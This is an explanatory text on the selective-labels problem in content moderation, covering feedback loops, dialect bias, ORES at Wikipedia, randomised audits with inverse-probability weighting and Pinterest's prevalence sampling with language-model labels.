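A classifier can learn a moderation standard only from posts that somebody has judged. On most platforms, people judge the posts that the classifier flags and some that readers report, so the labeled posts are not typical of the traffic. Researchers call these labels selective because an earlier decision determined which cases received them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring and social media moderation.

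D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. If a model would have refused one of them, D'Amour could check whether that person had repaid, but there was no such record for anyone the officers had refused and the model would have approved. A platform has the same gap in its records when a new classifier flags a post that the old one let through.

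### What the missing labels distort

In the running example, reviewers read the 1,790 flagged posts and find 800 harmful ones. If the platform calculates recall from these labels alone, it gets 100% instead of the true 80%, because reviewers labelled only posts that the classifier had flagged.

Training has a similar problem, because the platform has to decide how to treat the 98,210 posts that nobody reviewed. It can leave them out, but then 45% of its training posts are harmful, compared with 1% of its traffic. The classifier would then have to extrapolate to posts unlike the ones it already flags, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the extrapolation may be wrong. The platform can instead label every unreviewed post as harmless. Only 200 of those labels, or 0.2%, would be wrong, but those 200 posts are a fifth of all the harmful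 ones, and the classifier would be training on its own misses as examples of harmless posts.

Missing labels also make it hard to judge a replacement classifier. Suppose the new classifier flags 1,500 of the same posts. Reviewers have already checked 1,300 of them and found 750 harmful, but nobody has reviewed the other 200. The new classifier's precision is then somewhere between 50% (if none of the 200 are harmful) and 63% (if all are). Reviewing the 200 posts would determine its precision, but not its recall.

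The platform can still find out which of two classifiers has the higher recall by splitting its traffic in half at random, running one classifier on each half and having people review every post that either one flags. If reviewers confirm 800 harmful posts in one half and 880 in the other, the second classifier's recall is about 10% higher, because both halves contain roughly the same number of harmful posts. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that rests on the same reasoning. The comparison works only if reviewers apply the same standard to both halves, and it doesn't show whether the two recalls are 80% and 88% or 20% and 22%.

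Labels also arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system in which each case must wait in a queue for an expert before it gets a label. On a platform with a long review queue, the training data will therefore contain the fewest examples of the newest kinds of abuse.

### Approved, removed and never-reviewed comments

Outside researchers can often find out which comments moderators removed, but not which of the remaining comments they reviewed and approved. Many therefore use any comment still online as an example of an acceptable one. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) measured how this shortcut affects a classifier.

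Some Reddit communities publish their moderation logs through a bot. Samory collected more than four million moderator actions from over 400 of these communities, covering more than two years. The study used the 49 English-language communities that had at least 100 approved and 100 removed comments. Samory excluded comments shorter than 50 characters and those on which moderators had reversed their decisions.

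Samory grouped the approved comments into eight topics of similar size, including sarcasm, swearing, race and gender, political ideology and complaints about moderators. Approved comments fell between the other two groups, and closer to the removed ones, in toxicity (as scored by Perspective), anger, swearing and sexual references. They also received the most favourable votes from other users.

Approved comments resembled removed comments mostly in tone. Samory also compared comments by meaning, matching each approved comment with the most similar removed comment and the most similar never-reviewed one. In two-thirds of the communities, the never-reviewed match was closer on average.

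Samory then trained simple word-count classifiers for each community. One version learned to separate removed comments from never-reviewed ones, and the other to separate removed comments from approved ones. Each test set was half removed comments, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the median accuracy across communities.

| Training data | Tested on removed and never-reviewed | Tested on removed and approved |
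|---|---|---|
| Removed and never-reviewed | 74% | 58% |
| Removed and approved | 60% | 66% |

The version trained on never-reviewed comments classified only 46% of approved comments as acceptable. If it had acted on its own, it would have removed more than half of the comments moderators had reviewed and kept. The version trained on approved comments classified 59% of never-reviewed comments as acceptable.

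The relevant figure depends on the classifier's job. If it scans all traffic, which is mostly ordinary conversation, 74% is the better guide. If it helps moderators review comments that already look suspicious, its accuracy is closer to 58%. PluRule, the benchmark of Reddit rule violations, also pairs removed comments with ones that moderators had not acted on, so its results may overstate how accurately a classifier would judge suspicious comments.

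The classifiers tended to reject approved comments that contained swearing, sexual references or words such as "you" and "they". But all the features Samory measured predicted these errors only weakly (a pseudo-R² of 0.05), so bad language explained little of the problem.

### Substitutes for missing approvals

A platform can avoid this problem by saving its moderators' approvals. For researchers who lack these records, Samory tested five kinds of unreviewed comments as substitutes for approved ones.

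| Never-reviewed comments used in training | Result on removed and approved comments |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 58% accuracy, 46% of approved comments recognised |
| With the lowest user votes | 59% accuracy, 54% recognised |
| Most similar to removed comments | 59% accuracy, 53% recognised |
| With the highest user votes | Similar accuracy to the lowest-voted, but fewer recognised |
| By authors who had had comments removed | Less accurate than random |
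| Most toxic | Least accurate of all |

The two best substitutes improved recognition by seven or eight points but barely changed accuracy, so the classifiers must have missed more of the removed comments. Highly toxic comments probably worked badly as substitutes because many of them broke the rules and no moderator had noticed. Labelling them acceptable would have taught the classifier to accept violations.

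These effects may be larger or smaller in other systems. Word-count models can't use context, and a current language model might tell approved comments from removed ones much better. The communities had also chosen to publish their logs, often because their members worried about censorship, so their moderators may approve more provocative comments than other moderators would. Samory also excluded short comments, including many plain slurs, which are easy to classify. But with any model, a test that leaves out the comments moderators found worth checking can't measure how well a classifier handles them.

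### How a feedback loop develops

Selective labels do more damage when a platform retrains on them repeatedly. This can create a feedback loop, in which a classifier's decisions shape the data it is later trained on. A small difference in scores can start the loop.

Dialect is one possible source of this bias. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a widely used open toxicity model on 10,000 tweets that were probably in African-American English and 10,000 that were probably in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. Another model had assigned the dialects, and nobody had checked which tweets were really abusive, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap is error. Either way, a platform that used this model with a single threshold would flag posts in African-American English more often.

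Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts in each of two dialects, and 100 posts in each are harmful.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 300 | 50 |
| Harmful posts missed | 10 | 50 |

Reviewers read 390 posts in dialect A and 100 in dialect B. Even if they judge every post correctly, the log contains 90 harmful posts in A and 50 in B, so A appears to have almost twice as much abuse. If the platform counts unreviewed posts as harmless and retrains, the classifier gets more examples of abuse in A and learns to treat the 50 harmful posts it missed in B as harmless. In the next round it will probably flag even fewer harmful posts in B. Reviewers will then spend more of their time on A, and the gap in the log will widen.

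The 300 approvals in dialect A have the opposite effect. Only 23% of the reviewed posts in A are harmful, compared with 50% in B. A classifier trained on these approvals can learn to give lower scores to harmless posts in A. So the cycle can correct false positives if the platform saves approvals and reviewers don't just confirm the flags. It can't correct the 50 misses in B, because no reviewer sees them.

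This fits the conclusion in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) that feedback loops can reinforce, preserve or reduce bias. The paper also describes a loop that changes who uses a system instead of how its data is labelled. Speakers whom the system serves badly stop using it, so it receives even less data from them. In one simulation of a site that recommends content, users who were shown nothing of interest left, and newcomers resembled those who had stayed. One group shrank from 504 of about 1,000 users to 89. If people who write in dialect A leave because the platform keeps removing their harmless posts, the platform will also lose the approvals that could have corrected the classifier.

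Labels can be concentrated on particular individuals as well as dialects. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that a single author accounted for 70% of the sexist tweets in one well-known hate-speech dataset and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on these tweets may learn to recognise that author's style instead of sexism or racism.

### A runaway loop in policing

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this kind of loop can turn a tiny difference in crime rates into a total difference in where police go. In their model, an officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day, with a probability proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there, and records crimes only in the neighbourhood visited. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% of the time in the other, the officer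 eventually spends all their time in the second. If the rates are equal, the split of visits settles at a random value centred on the split in the starting records, and further visits don't correct it to reflect the equal rates.

Reports from residents weaken the effect because they don't depend on where the officer goes. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the neighbourhood with more crime gets 53.6% of visits, close to its 52.4% share of crime, if reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight. It gets about 71% if reports have only 5% of the weight. User reports on a social network probably help in the same way, but only for kinds of abuse that readers are willing to report.

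The model is a worse case than moderation in one respect, because it counts crimes but not the visits on which the officer found nothing. A platform that records approvals can divide the number of harmful posts it finds by the number of posts it reviews, which would show that two places with rates of 10% and 11% are nearly the same. To do this, it must review some posts from both places, including posts that the classifier doesn't already suspect.

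### When bias grows and when it stays stable

Some platforms also retrain on labels that no person has checked, such as automatic removals. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far bias can grow in that case. In each round of their model, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. Let δ be the largest amount by which training can shift the bias away from the level in the training data. Then, however many rounds there are,

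total growth in bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m.

If δ is 2 percentage points, the bias can grow by at most 4 points when people supply half of the new labels, and by at most 10 points when they supply a fifth. When they supply 1%, the limit is 200 points, which is too high to constrain the bias. The result assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

Two experiments with images show both outcomes. In the first, half of the pictures were of dogs, which the model could recognise easily. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had grown by 0.3 percentage points when people supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when they supplied a fifth. In the second, models labelled the people in pictures of activities such as cooking. In the categories that Taori and Hashimoto tracked, about 70% of the people in the original data were women, but the first model already labelled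 90% as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when people supplied half of the labels and 97% when they supplied a fifth. Human labels barely helped in this experiment because most of the increase had happened in the first round.

The bias comes from how classifiers handle uncertain cases. Suppose a phrase is harmful in 60% of the posts that contain it, and the classifier can't tell which, so it gives each post a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags them all. If people have labelled 100 such posts and the platform adds 400 automatic labels, 460 of the 500 posts are now labelled harmful, or 92%. A model that labelled a random 60% of the posts harmful would keep the share at 60%, but platforms shouldn't remove posts at random. The platform could get the same benefit by storing the score of 0.6, rather than the decision, as the training label.

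Accuracy is a poor indicator of this bias. In the dog experiment, more data raised the models' accuracy by about two points even as the bias grew.

These settings only partly resemble moderation. Automatic removals that enter the training data unchecked act like the k machine labels, as do unreviewed posts that the platform counts as harmless. But in Taori and Hashimoto's model, the human labels come from a random sample, while a platform's reviewers mostly see what the classifier flagged. Their limit therefore doesn't apply to labels from an ordinary review queue. The model also assumes that the mix of posts stays the same, but people whose posts are removed change their wording or leave. None of the experiments retrained a harmful-content classifier. The toxicity experiment used a sentence-completion model, and the share of toxic completions either stayed at 14.5% or fell to 11.5%, depending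 on the method used to select words.

### Why Wikimedia did not train on reviews guided by ORES

ORES scores each Wikipedia edit for how likely it is to damage an article. Volunteers wanted it because, as Halfaker and Geiger (2019) explain in *ORES*, checking all 290,000 daily edits across Wikipedia's languages would take 483 hours of work a day at ten edits a minute. With a good model, reviewers could skip 90% of those edits and still see almost all the blatant vandalism. The English model had 55.5% recall and 34% precision for damaging edits.

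Editing tools highlight edits that ORES scores highly, and people then revert them or leave them alone. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Save ORES-guided edit-review decision data to improve accuracy of ORES models* (2016) records a proposal to save those decisions and use them to keep tuning the scores. One participant recalled that Halfaker, who led the work on ORES, had objected that the decisions were not directly suitable for training, because ORES had influenced them and training on them would create a feedback loop.

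*ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that ORES predictions affect whether people revert an edit. The highlighting determines which edits people look at, and it may also sway their judgement of those edits. Weighting can correct for which edits get reviewed if the platform knows each edit's chance of review, but it can't correct for any effect on people's judgement.

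The developers did think the false positives were worth saving. False positives show which kinds of edit the model gets wrong, as users' reports did for ClueBot NG, and this helps developers decide what to work on next.

ORES-Inspect makes the search for patterns of error more systematic. It draws on 35.6 million edits from 2019 and shows volunteers only those where ORES and the community disagreed, meaning that ORES rated an edit damaging and nobody reverted it within a year, or rated it harmless and somebody did. Volunteers can narrow the search, for example to newcomers' edits, and label what they find. Levonian and colleagues had not yet reported any audits done with it.

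Checking only the edits where ORES's prediction differs from what editors did is an efficient way to find errors, but it misses the errors they share. If ORES rates a damaging edit as good and no editor reverts it, the edit never appears in ORES-Inspect. Neither does a good edit that someone wrongly reverted because ORES had highlighted it. ORES-Inspect therefore can't measure how many errors the model makes in total.

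### Random audits and weighting

To measure recall, a platform has to review some posts that the classifier did not flag. Suppose people review a random 1% of the 98,210 unflagged posts in the running example, or 982 posts. They will find about two harmful ones. Each reviewed post represents 100 unflagged posts, so two harmful ones imply about 200 misses. Adding the 800 harmful posts that reviewers found among the flagged ones gives an estimated total of 1,000 and an estimated recall of 80%.

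This is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting, which gives each reviewed post a weight of

1 / its chance of review.

Flagged posts have a weight of 1 because reviewers read all of them, and audited posts have a weight of 100. The weights also make the reviewed posts reflect the make-up of the traffic. Of the 2,772 reviewed posts, 802 (29%) are harmful, but the weighted share is 1%.

The estimate is very imprecise because it depends on so few harmful posts. With two in the audit, the 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 24 to 722, and the interval for recall from about 53% to 97%. Larger audits narrow these intervals, but slowly. In roughly one audit in seven of this size, reviewers would find no harmful posts, and the estimated recall would be 100%.

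| Share of unflagged posts audited | Posts to review | Harmful posts found, on average | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 982 | 2 | 53% to 97% |
| 5% | 4,911 | 10 | 69% to 89% |
| 10% | 9,821 | 20 | 72% to 87% |

Even the 1% audit adds 55% to the work of reviewing 1,790 flagged posts, and almost all the posts in it are harmless. If the platform receives 100,000 posts a day, it can pool ten daily 1% audits to get an estimate about as precise as one from a single 10% audit. This works only if the classifier and the traffic stay much the same over those ten days.

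Comparing groups requires reviewing even more posts. In the two-dialect example, the classifier missed 50 harmful posts among the 9,900 unflagged ones in dialect B. A 1% audit would usually find at most one of them. To find about ten, people would have to review 20% of those unflagged posts, or 1,980. The platform could audit dialect B more heavily than the rest and use the weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

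The weights are less useful for training. The two harmful posts from the 1% audit would make up a fifth of the total weight of harmful posts, so a retrained classifier might learn their accidental details, such as a username or a football team. Capping the weights reduces this risk but also makes the misses count for less than they should. A platform can sensibly use the weights from the start to measure recall and fit calibration curves, but wait to retrain on audited misses until it has collected many of them.

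Weighting can't correct for posts that had no chance of review. If the audit skips private groups or posts in a language that no reviewer reads, the platform learns nothing about the classifier's recall there. User reports don't solve this, because the platform can't calculate a post's weight without knowing how likely a reader was to report it.

### How Pinterest gets more from each review

The audit can be more precise for the same effort if it concentrates on posts more likely to be harmful. Suppose 8,210 of the unflagged posts have middling scores and contain 180 of the 200 misses, while the other 90,000 have very low scores and contain 20. The platform audits one in 20 of the first group and one in 160 of the second, or about 970 posts. Each harmful post the audit finds counts as 20 misses if it is in the first group and 160 if it is in the second. The estimate is still right on average,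 but its typical error falls from about 141 misses to about 82.

In most audits, reviewers would find no harmful posts in the low-scoring group, and the estimate would be around 180. In about one audit in nine, they would find at least one, and each would add 160 to the estimate. An interval calculated from an audit that found none will be too narrow, because it doesn't reflect the large weight a harmful post from that group would have had.

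Pinterest uses this idea every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates prevalence, which they define as the share of all views that go to content breaking a policy. In its standard settings, an item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant).

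The constant gives items with very low scores some chance of selection. A language model then labels the selected items, and the system estimates

prevalence = Σ(views × label / chance) / Σ(views / chance),

where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If two items have equal views but one has 50 times the other's chance of selection, it has one-fiftieth of the other's weight. The risk scores affect only which items the system selects, so the estimate doesn't depend on their being right.

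Dobi and colleagues tested the method on 300,000 simulated items, of which 0.5% broke the policy. With 10,000 selections, using the risk score as well as views made the 95% interval about 46% narrower than using views alone. The share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. In a year of real use in three policy areas, the risk scores raised that share by six to 11 times. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures secret, so the 46% comes only from the simulation.

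Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sample broke the policy, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This happened because a few violations with low scores had such large weights that they largely determined the estimate. Outdated risk scores did less harm, widening the interval by 27% to 63% while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

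If Pinterest shows a violating item to fewer people, prevalence falls but recall doesn't change, because the classifier still misses the item. To estimate recall, a platform would apply the same weighting to posts and leave out the views.

### When the labels in an audit are wrong

Pinterest can afford to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area because a language model does most of the work, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Taking the majority verdict of three model judgements gave results close to those of one trained reviewer, with a combined measure of precision and recall 0.6 points lower in one policy area and 1.8 points lower in another. But an audit of rare harms is extremely sensitive to false positives, whoever makes them. Let θ be the true share of harmful posts, r the share of them that the labeller recognises and f the share of harmless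 posts that the labeller wrongly calls harmful. The audit will then measure

r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

Suppose the labeller in the 1% audit recognises 90% of harmful posts and wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful. It will label about seven posts as harmful instead of two, and five of the seven will be harmless. Because each audited post represents 100 posts, the platform will estimate about 670 misses and a recall of 54%, when the true figures are 200 and 80%.

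If the platform knows r and f, it can reverse the formula:

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. Here it recovers the 200 misses exactly. But the estimate rises to about 310 if the platform believes that f is 0.4%, and falls to about 90 if it believes that f is 0.6%. People would have to check roughly 19,000 harmless posts to estimate f even that precisely. Pinterest therefore publishes the uncorrected figure most of the time. It applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's labels is large enough to look like a real change.

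Pinterest estimates r and f by having people check a random part of each day's sample, chosen with the same probabilities. A separate set of test items chosen for convenience could give the wrong rates, because the model may make more mistakes on widely seen or risky content. When prevalence jumps, the system labels the same items again, and specialists check the violations that affect the estimate most before anyone treats the rise as real.

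A smaller platform could have experts check every audited post that the labeller flags as harmful. In the example, they would read seven posts and remove the five false positives, leaving an estimate of about 180 misses, or a recall of 82%. This doesn't help with harmful posts that the labeller overlooks, and a language model may overlook the same coded threats or unfamiliar slang as the classifier. If it recognised only half of the classifier's misses, the estimated recall would be 89%. To discover this error, people would have to read posts that both systems had passed as harmless, and only about one in 1,000 of those would be harmful.
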